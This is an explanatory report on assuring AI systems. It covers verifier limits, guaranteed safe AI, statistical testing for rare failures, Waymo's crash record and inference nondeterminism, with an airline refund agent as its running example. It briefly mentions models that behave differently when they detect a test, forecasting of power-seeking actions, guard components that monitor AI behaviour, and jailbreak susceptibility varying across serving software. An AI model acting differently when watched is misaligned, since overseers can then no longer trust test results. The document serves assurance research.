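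Transformers are hard to verify largely because of attention, a step that takes a weighted average of information from different tokens. Each weight depends on the scores of all the tokens, so changing one score changes every weight. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found a fast way to calculate the lowest possible average when each score can vary within its own range. They sort the *K* tokens from lowest to highest by the value each contributes. The average is lowest when the tokens up to some point in the list have their highest allowed scores and the rest have their lowest, so there are only *K* + 1 combinations to compare instead of 2ᴷ.

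On a small model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the method raised the share of correctly classified images that had a proof from 20% to 78% at one level of permitted pixel changes. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. In a separate test on synthetic data, proofs succeeded in 18% of trials with 4 tokens, 0.7% with 16, and none with 32 or more. An airline's refund policy is much longer than 32 tokens.

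### The cost of making a network provable

Developers can make proofs easier by using certified training, which calculates bounds on the network's outputs and penalises the network when those bounds allow a wrong answer. This favours parameters for which the bounds are tight, but usually makes the network less accurate.

Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that label images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Colour values in the images run from 0 to 255, and a limit of 2/255 allows each value to change by up to 2. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change alters the label.

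| Permitted change | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Checks timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Regular | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Regular | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Networks trained only for accuracy routinely exceed 95% on these images. A buyer who requires proofs at 2/255 therefore loses more than ten percentage points of ordinary accuracy and still has no proof for about a third of the images. With proofs at 8/255, a change people would barely notice, the network mislabels over 40% of the unaltered images.

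Certified accuracy can understate how robust a network is, because a check that times out doesn't determine whether the network is robust on that input. At 2/255, the wide network's true figure could be from 60% to almost 75%, and the regular network's from 66% to almost 73%, so the table can't show which is more robust. Across these four networks and two others, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each. Those unsettled checks alone took about 35 days of computing.

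### Errors and rounding

Verifiers also produce incorrect results. The organisers recorded 955 from Agate, whose developer found a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, had 94, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one. These counts include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a claim that no counterexample exists is harder, and the competition accepts such a claim unless another tool finds a valid counterexample, so a tool can get credit for a good guess. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches around those with the most extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if none of the outputs it found violate it. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", yet 204 of them counted as correct.

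One benchmark tests for false proofs by including counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them and Vibecheck found 39, but no other tool found more than 14. If only the other tools had entered, many false proofs could have gone unnoticed. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to supply a proof that separate software can check.

Rounding can make two tools disagree even when neither has a bug. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round when they run the network. Suppose a network's output should never be negative and its exact minimum is 0.00001. A rounding error of 0.00003 could make the computer return −0.00002. One tool could then correctly prove that the exact network's output is never negative, while another finds an input for which the computer returns a negative number.

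Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a task's rules within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct. In 2026 the input had to lie exactly within the stated region, and the organisers calculated the output with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample that worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earned full points but didn't count against tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could still give different results on other software. For a deployed system, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic is therefore safe to rely on only if its margin is larger than any rounding error.

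### Why robustness doesn't establish correct refunds

Most of the image benchmarks test local robustness, which means that the network gives the same label to every input within a small distance of a particular example. Proving this doesn't show that the network labels other examples correctly. Even near the original example, the proof shows that the label is correct only if someone labelled that example correctly, since a network can give the same wrong label to every nearby input.

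For text, even defining a small distance is hard. "Please cancel my booking" and "Please don't cancel my booking" differ by one word but require opposite actions, while a two-page letter and a three-word message can require the same action. The sentence-classifier benchmark tries to measure distance by meaning instead of spelling. Its designers wrote variations of a sentence, used a language model to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The verifier then had to prove that a small network gave the same label throughout the box. It found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, although a box can contain points that don't correspond to any real sentence. The proofs cover the small network but not the language model that produced the numbers.

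Verifiers can prove more useful properties when the inputs are measurements. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, contributed a benchmark with networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor readings. Some properties require the estimate to fall within an expected range whenever the readings are within given limits, and others require it to move in the right direction as a reading changes. Seven tools settled all 62 tasks. An airline could ask for similar proofs about a small fraud-scoring network, for example that the score never rises when a customer's number of past disputes falls.

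The refund agent has no comparable region of inputs. Its behaviour depends on the conversation, the booking records and the results of earlier tool calls, and engineers can state only part of its policy exactly.

### Guarantees for systems that use language models

An alternative to a proof is a statistical guarantee. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) propose comparing a language model with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with a fixed number of states and numerical weights on the moves between them. Established algorithms can analyse such a machine. A statistical test on samples of the model's text then checks, at a chosen confidence level, that the probability distributions of the model and the automaton differ by no more than a chosen amount ε.

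This difference is the sum, over all possible texts, of the gaps between the two probabilities, so the probability of any event can differ by at most ε/2. Even if the automaton never issued a forbidden refund, the model could issue one in up to a fraction ε/2 of sessions. To limit this to 1 in 1,000 sessions, the airline would need an ε of 0.002. The method for building the automaton works only for one-layer transformers, so this isn't yet an option for a real agent.

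The airline could get a stronger guarantee from ordinary code placed around the model, such as Zhang and colleagues' coded gate. Engineers could then prove that no cancellation reaches the database unless the booking record satisfies the exact rules. The proof would hold for any customer message, and would still hold if the airline switched to another model. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, lists proofs about the code surrounding AI systems among the approaches worth developing.

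A gate can check whether a customer bought insurance, but the model may still have to judge whether the customer's explanation counts as a health reason. A gate that only blocks actions also cannot stop the agent from refusing a valid claim.

For some tasks, a computer can check the model's output, which makes a proof about the model unnecessary. For example, readers of Anthropic's computer-checked proof of its 3-SAT algorithm need to trust the proof checker and confirm that the theorem is stated correctly, but they don't need to trust the model. The same approach works for code. A model could write a program that decides refund eligibility and a proof that the program meets a specification. Once a checker accepted the proof, the airline could run the program for every request without using the model.

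Song and colleagues point out that this works only for the part of a system's knowledge that it can turn into verified code. They compare such a system to a physicist who could program a method for steering a rocket but not the method their own brain uses to recognise their mother. The specification can also be wrong. If it ignores time zones, a program proven to follow its 24-hour rule will refuse some valid refunds.

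### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), and a British public research agency has funded work on the idea. Their approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of certainty.

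The case for this approach is strongest for systems that are too capable or too dangerous to assess by trial and error. Testers can't try every action such a system might take, and the system might behave differently if it detects a test. A proof would cover every action that the world model describes. The effort of writing proofs has long been an obstacle, but AI systems can now do much of that work. A small, well-tested program could check the proofs, so people wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote them. In principle, the system being assessed could help to write the proof of its own safety.

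The main objection is that nobody can prove that the world model matches the world, or that the specification captures what people want. The refund agent's world model might leave out a second payment system that also issues refunds, so a customer could be paid twice even though the proof is valid. Such gaps are more serious when an AI system uses its world model to search for the best plan, since a plan can score well only because of an error in the model. For many of the harms that worry people most, such as large-scale manipulation, no one has an accurate mathematical model of how people would respond.

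Supporters can reply that engineers already depend on models they can't prove correct. Aircraft designers, for example, test their models of airflow against measurements and add safety margins. A proof would at least separate the assumptions from the reasoning, so experts could examine and test each assumption instead of trying to make sense of billions of parameters. Developers could also require the guarantee to hold for a range of plausible world models, and switch to a simple backup system whenever observations didn't match any of them.

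This reply is convincing for systems with few connections to the outside world, such as software that changes records in a database, and for physical systems that engineers can measure well. It is much weaker for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people, because safety margins and a backup system don't help much if the model omits the way harm occurs. Song and colleagues concluded in 2025 that existing methods couldn't provide strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems. Dalrymple contributed to that document, and its planning committee included three of his co-authors on the 2024 proposal, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark.

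## Statistical testing and the cost of showing that failures are rare

When nobody can prove that a system meets a requirement, an assessor can run it many times and count the failures. This works for any system, as long as someone can tell a right result from a wrong one. Testing takes more runs when failures must be rarer, and the strictest requirements would take far more runs than anyone could carry out.

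### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose an agent fails each request with probability *p*, and the result of one request has no effect on the next. The probability that it handles *n* requests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the assessor makes *n* large enough that an agent with a rate of *p* would pass at most 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

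The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*.

| Claim | Highest permitted rate | Failure-free record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | 1 per 1,000 requests | About 3,000 requests |
| Deaths on US roads | 1.09 per 100 million miles | About 275 million miles |
| Critical aircraft system | 1 catastrophic failure per billion hours | About 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years for one system |

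The road figure comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The 95% is a property of the test. It doesn't mean that an agent that passed has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that also depends on how common good agents are. The test can also reject good agents. An agent that fails 1 request in 2,000 comfortably meets the airline's requirement, yet it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs. If the assessor decides beforehand to allow one failure, the test needs about 4,700 runs. Restarting the test after a failure isn't a fair alternative, because an agent with a 5% chance of passing each time is more likely than not to pass at least once in 14 attempts.

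Testing fairness can take more runs than testing reliability. If about half of all requests lead to a refund, an assessor needs roughly 19,000 requests from each group to measure the difference between two groups' refund rates to within one percentage point. Submitting each case twice, changing only the detail that indicates the customer's group, needs fewer runs. If 2% of the pairs get different decisions, about 770 pairs give the same precision.

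### Why testing can't establish ultra-high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that just meets the aviation target still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many such systems. They concluded that no existing method could show that complex software was this reliable. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

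Running many copies of a system at once shortens testing, but not enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running continuously, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

Engineers also tried to extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would need to fix 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testers find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining bugs are those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only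 once in 5,000 years of running.

Redundancy would make failures very rare if programs failed independently. Three programs that each fail on 1 input in 1,000 would then all fail together on only 1 in a billion. But in experiments, separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), AI agents built on the same model have the same problem.

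Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before a failure at the aviation target is over a million years for a flight controller that takes ten inputs a second, but 16 months for a system that takes one input a day. The refund agent is closer to the second system because an airline can simulate thousands of separate conversations at the same time.

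When simulation makes it easy to run many tests, the quality of the test matters more. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle now limited what such tests could show. They also said they had not set a fixed numerical limit, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. For the refund agent, an oracle that misses half of all failures at random doubles the number of runs needed. If the oracle always misses a certain kind of failure, such as missing customer consent, no number of runs will reveal it.

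### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has the best evidence so far that a trained system can be reliable in a complicated public environment. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By Waymo's own analysis, they had 82% fewer crashes involving an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

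Waymo counts its own crashes from federally required reports, regardless of who was at fault. The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of total mileage in the same counties, for passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes. Without that increase, the reduction would still be about 74%, rather than 82%. But the comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, and it pools all versions of the software.

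The same mileage gives much stronger evidence about some outcomes than others. The approximate counts below follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |

Chance can't plausibly explain any of these gaps, but it could explain a gap in a single city. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths in Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about two such crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time. Deaths are rarer, and Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to compare them separately. At the national rate in the RAND report, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths, so even a record of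 no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, compared about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). These were crashes serious enough to report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), and in Austin Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate. In San Francisco Waymo's rate was only 35% lower, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), whereas Waymo's own analysis found 90% fewer injury crashes there. Both figures can be right because the two studies cover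 different years and kinds of crash. Both studies found that Waymo's cars crash less overall, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the comparison.

### The freeway pause

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them. In May 2026 the company stopped using freeways to improve how its cars handled construction zones. The day before, it had suspended all service in four southern cities because of extreme weather, after some cars drove into flooded areas (SFist, 2026). Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that the company also recalled about 4,000 cars because of 13 incidents in which cars entered closed construction zones on freeways.

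Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year, but the problem returned. On November 5, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred it on November 11. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide. Waymo says the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries.

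The ban is compatible with Waymo's good record on city streets, because California's regulators were concerned with different conditions and counted more than crashes as failures. A low crash rate on city streets is weak evidence of how the cars handle closed freeway lanes, and a car that drives into a construction zone without hitting anything doesn't add to the crash count.

The return of the problem also shows why a repair needs new evidence, which miles driven before the repair can't provide. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a fix can fail or introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in it is to run the repaired system for a long time.

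### Using prior evidence to shorten the test

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine that knowledge with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini showed that, for an assessor who starts with no knowledge, a system that has run for *t* hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours without failure. An assessor who wants a 50% chance of a million more failure-free hours after only 1,000 hours of testing must therefore have already believed that the system was roughly that reliable.

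The result can depend heavily on the details of the prior belief, which are hard to justify. Researchers at City, University of London developed conservative Bayesian inference to reduce this problem. The assessor states only a partial belief, and the method uses the least favourable complete belief consistent with it.

Suppose an assessor has confidence *θ* that the refund agent fails at most 1 request in 10,000, and makes no other assumption. The airline wants 95% confidence that it fails at most 1 in 1,000. In the least favourable case, the agent's failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 with probability *θ*, and otherwise just above 1 in 1,000. After *n* clean runs, the confidence that it meets the airline's requirement is

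*θ* × 0.9999ⁿ / (*θ* × 0.9999ⁿ + (1 − *θ*) × 0.999ⁿ)

| Prior confidence, *θ* | Clean runs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 5,710 |
| 50% | About 3,270 |
| 90% | About 830 |

Only the strong prior saves much testing, and it needs evidence of its own. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if we start with no knowledge of the success rate and then see *n* successes in *n* projects, the expected chance that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight would therefore justify a 90% chance of success for the next one. But here a success means an earlier agent that failed on at most 1 request in 10,000, and showing that takes about 30,000 runs without a failure for each agent. The new agent must also be similar to the earlier ones, and nobody has a convincing way to measure similarity between pieces of software, let alone trained networks.

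### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

An ordinary test records only whether each response was acceptable, so a request with a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure almost always looks the same as a safe one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the probability that each test query will produce an unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the queries with the highest probabilities. When the behaviour is writing a particular text, testers can calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities without waiting for the model to write it.

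The method uses extreme value theory, which flood engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. It predicts that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the negative logarithm of the highest failure probability among them shrinks by a roughly constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 485 million chance of causing a failure, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 22,000 chance. The negative logarithm has halved, from 20 to 10. If it keeps halving, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a chance of about 1 in 150, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 12. A developer could therefore see no failures in a 1,000-query test and still learn from the forecast that failures are likely after release.

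The forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as the researchers had tested, and for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and choosing power-seeking actions. This makes the method useful for finding problems before release, but a forecast is weaker than a statistical bound. It assumes that the trend continues and that users send the same kinds of queries as the testers, which people trying to trick a model don't do.

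### When 3,000 runs aren't enough

The 3/*p* rule assumes independent trials. An assessor could get 3,000 runs from the original airline test by repeating each of its 50 tasks 60 times. But if the agent's success depends entirely on the task, the repetitions add no information, and 50 tasks without a failure show only that it fails on less than about 6% of tasks like these. Failures in use can also come in groups. All of Waymo's cars run closely related software, and three of them entered the same closure on the same day.

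Test evidence also depends on the system staying the same. Pan and colleagues warn that evidence may no longer be valid after a change to the model, prompt, tools or policy, and recommend retesting whatever the change affects. An airline that rents a model from a vendor may not know when the model has changed. Waymo's pooled figures are good evidence about the service's overall effect so far, but weaker evidence about its latest software.

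Finally, the test requests must resemble those in real use. Suppose the agent fails on 1% of requests from passengers stranded by a storm and on no others. If these passengers send 1% of the test requests, the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the agent has a 74% chance of completing 3,000 test runs without a failure. In a month when storms account for 30% of requests, it fails 3 times in 1,000, three times the permitted rate. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so even realistic requests may not give a representative result.

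An assessor can reduce these problems by writing more tasks, retesting after updates and reporting results separately for storms and other difficult conditions.

### Relying on simpler parts

Since testing alone can't support very strong claims, engineers of aircraft and other critical systems also rely on a thorough understanding of the design. They identify what could go wrong, show how the design prevents it, and check that the finished system follows the design. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that this isn't currently feasible for trained networks because nobody understands their inner workings well enough. They therefore recommend trusting the network as little as possible and adding simpler components, called guards, that monitor its behaviour and block dangerous actions. A guard can use AI if a simpler guard checks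 it, so that the strongest claims depend on ordinary, well-understood engineering.

They contrast this "dependability" perspective with a "trustworthiness" perspective, which tries to make the AI component itself reliable through training and testing. They see value in both but doubt that the second alone can support strong claims, and they consider the proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative.

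A guard can reduce the testing needed for the refund agent. Suppose the airline can tolerate one forbidden refund per million requests. Testing the agent alone would take about 3 million runs without a forbidden refund. If the agent attempts a forbidden refund at most once per 1,000 requests, and the guard misses at most one in 1,000 of these attempts, the agent and guard together meet the target. About 3,000 trials without a failure could support each figure. But an agent that attempts forbidden refunds this rarely would need at least 3 million requests to produce 3,000 attempts for testing the guard. The testers would have to invent most of the attempts, and the invented ones might be easier to catch. This is another reason to use a coded gate that can be proved correct wherever the rules are exact.

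Guards are much harder to build for a driverless car. Simple code can stop a car from entering a closed lane only if it receives data showing that the lane is closed, and that data usually comes from a trained network that interprets camera images. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this problem and suggest using several different systems to perceive the surroundings and dividing the operating conditions into narrow sets that engineers can assess separately. Different systems can still miss the same unusual sign, so an assessor would need to measure how often they fail together.

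## Experiments that run the same model on the same input

Two customers who send the refund agent's underlying model exactly the same text can get different answers, even at a temperature of zero, although statistical tests treat the agent as one fixed system. Researchers have traced most of this variation to rounding and measured how much it changes a model's text and scores.

### How rounding changes an answer

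Rounding makes a total depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps four digits and adds 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1000 + 0.4, it rounds 1000.4 to 1000, and adding the other 0.4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 1000.8 to 1001.

Language models often run with even less precision than this. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, compared three number formats. BF16, a common choice, stores 7 binary digits after the leading digit, while FP16 stores 10 and FP32 stores 23. In BF16, neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a token score of 20.05 is rounded to 20.

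The order of the additions depends partly on how many requests other customers send at the same time. Servers process requests in batches because this is much more efficient than handling them one at a time. The graphics processor (GPU) runs small programs called kernels, each of which performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. A kernel splits each long sum into parts, and how it splits the sum can depend on the batch size. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), varying batch sizes are the largest source of differences between runs.

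The AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that the result for one request can change with the number of other requests in the batch, because kernels often aren't batch-invariant. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel calculations finish, but the lab found that most kernels return exactly the same numbers when they process the same batch twice. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the batch effect also occurs on other kinds of processor. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which customers can't see or control, so the variation looks random to them.

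These tiny differences affect the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the two answers used different words at this point. Each run then continued from different text, and the answers could differ more with every token.

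Long answers have more chances to diverge. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. It never changed between two runs of the texts one at a time. If each token had a 0.19% chance of changing, about 17% of 100-token answers and 85% of 1,000-token answers would diverge.

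Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct completions. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

### Sampling, updates and changed prompts

Besides rounding, deliberate random sampling at temperatures above zero can make a model answer the same question differently. A tester can repeat the random draws by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, but the text may still change if rounding alters the probabilities.

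The provider may also have changed the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that cloud companies sometimes replace a model with a new version under the same name without announcing it. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with each response to help customers notice such changes. Better kernels can't prevent them, so an airline that needs repeatable results also needs a contract or a technical arrangement that keeps the model fixed.

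Sometimes outputs differ because the prompt has changed. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the standard template for one Llama model inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the new date led to different answers on up to 38% of problems, which looked like a difference between GPUs. They held the date constant for their final measurements.

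### Large changes in text, small changes in scores

Yuan and colleagues measured how much benchmark scores vary at temperature zero. They ran four models in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores, roughly their typical distance from the average, for two models with about 7 billion parameters each. The reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers.

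| Model | Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 9.15 points | 5.74 | 0 |
| Reasoning | MATH500 (500 problems) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | MATH500 (500 problems) | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

The 9-point figure is due in large part to the small size of the test. AIME 2024, from an American mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. If a model had an even chance of solving each problem, its score would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points through luck alone, so the variation is not evidence that some configurations are better than others. On MATH500, the reasoning model's score varied by only about a point, even though more than 90% of its BF16 answers diverged at some point between configurations.

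The reasoning model varied more, partly because it writes longer answers. The length of its AIME answers in BF16 also varied across configurations, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with about 200 for the ordinary model.

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) found much smaller effects. Roig, who works for Kamiwaza AI, tested 35 models on questions about documents, running each setting eight times and processing 172 billion tokens in total. For seven models run at temperature zero, accuracy differed by only 0.24 to 0.94 percentage points between Nvidia H200 and AMD MI300X chips. Results on Intel's Gaudi3 were within 1.5 points of the others, though the published comparison used a temperature of 1.

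Some of these differences may not be due to the make of chip. One model invented answers to 24.0% of trick questions on one H200 server and 21.6% on another, a gap almost as large as the one between Nvidia and AMD. The main exception to the pattern was DeepSeek V3.1, which scored two to three points higher on Nvidia chips when the documents were short. Roig suspects that the serving program, which loads the model and handles requests, caused this difference, because the two sets of servers used versions about two months apart.

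Roig compared scores, whereas Cooper and colleagues compared the text of the answers. They ran three models on three generations of Nvidia GPU at temperature zero. In BF16, the text differed between at least two of the GPUs for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test. The two studies are compatible, because a model can word most of its answers differently and still get about the same number right. Roig also averaged eight runs, which removes some of the variation a single run would show.

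An airline that tests its system at only one input length could also wrongly conclude that the system is repeatable. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that one small model's results didn't depend on batch size when its input was 512 tokens long. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at about 54% of positions.

### Hidden settings in serving programs

The largest differences in scores came more from software settings than from rounding. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models in five serving programs and compared the results with those from a sixth, widely used program. They used the same type of GPU, the same prompts and a temperature of zero, and sent one request at a time so that batch size couldn't affect the results.

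On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, the gap between the best and worst programs was 16.6 points for one model, 10.2 for another, and less than 0.4 for the other three. Most of the programs got the same GSM8K score in all 12 runs. In measurement science terms, their scores were repeatable but, for two of the models, not reproducible in other software.

Pape and colleagues traced most of the two large gaps to Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Ollama added an extra token to the start of the prompt and, by default, penalised tokens that had already appeared. The penalty is poorly suited to mathematics because written solutions often repeat the same numbers. Turning it off raised the score of the worst-affected model by 11.7 points, and removing the extra token in a separate test raised it by 7.4.

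Correcting these settings left other differences, which followed no consistent pattern. For example, turning off a feature that reuses earlier calculations raised one model's score on a set of 198 science questions by 3.5 points (only seven questions) in Ollama but lowered it by 0.5 points in another program.

The serving program can also affect security. One model's vulnerability to prompts designed to bypass its safety training varied by 8.9 points between programs. An airline should therefore test its agent in the software that customers will use, even if the vendor has tested the same model in other software. Readers often can't check which program produced a published result. Among 2,257 papers that ran models locally and released no code, only 36% named the serving program.

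### Identical text and stable decisions

Whether a change in wording matters depends on what the output is for. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured changes in text and in correctness separately, with prefix caching turned on and off. Prefix caching saves computation when many requests begin with the same text, as the refund agent's would, because each includes the airline's policy. Three models answered five sets of 200 GSM8K questions at temperature zero.

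Caching changed the text of 34–47% of answers, depending on the model, but changed average accuracy by less than one point. Some answers went from right to wrong (1.5% for one model) and others from wrong to right (1.4% for the same model), and these changes mostly cancelled out in the average. An airline might accept this because its overall error rate barely moves, but that doesn't help a customer who loses a refund because the answer changed.

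Verma distinguishes three standards that people may mean by reproducible results. The loosest requires overall statistics, such as an error rate, to agree within a stated margin. A stricter one requires the results of individual tasks to stay within a stated tolerance when the software changes, but allows the wording to differ. The strictest requires every token to be the same.

The refund agent's reliability and fairness requirements concern rates, so the first standard is enough for them. Before the airline changes its serving software, it should use the second, by running the same requests through both versions and counting the decisions that change in each direction. Identical text is most useful for finding faults, because engineers can replay a failure exactly. (To show a regulator what the agent told a customer, the airline only has to keep a copy.)

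A tester checks the explainability requirement by changing a fact in a booking and rerunning the case, which is a harder test to do without repeatability. If the decision sometimes changes when the booking stays the same, one pair of runs can't show that the changed fact made the difference. The tester can either make the system deterministic or run both versions of the booking many times and compare how often each leads to a refund. Repetition matters even more for agents than for single answers, because an early difference can lead to different tool calls.

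### What identical text costs

Batch-invariant kernels solve the problem on a single type of hardware by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. They are slower because the fastest order for one batch size may be inefficient for another. In one test, the new kernels increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42, according to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's developer forum. LMSYS has since built the approach into SGLang, one of the main serving programs.

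Making results match across different types of GPU is harder, because each type may use its own kernels and rounding. Switching from BF16 to FP32 makes the differences much smaller but, according to Yuan and colleagues, doubles memory use and running time. They developed a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the parameters in BF16 and converts them to FP32 for each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged in their tests.

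However, extra precision can't guarantee identical text. Cooper and colleagues found that the chance of two tokens swapping places is roughly proportional to the size of the rounding differences, so making those differences ten times smaller makes swaps about ten times rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

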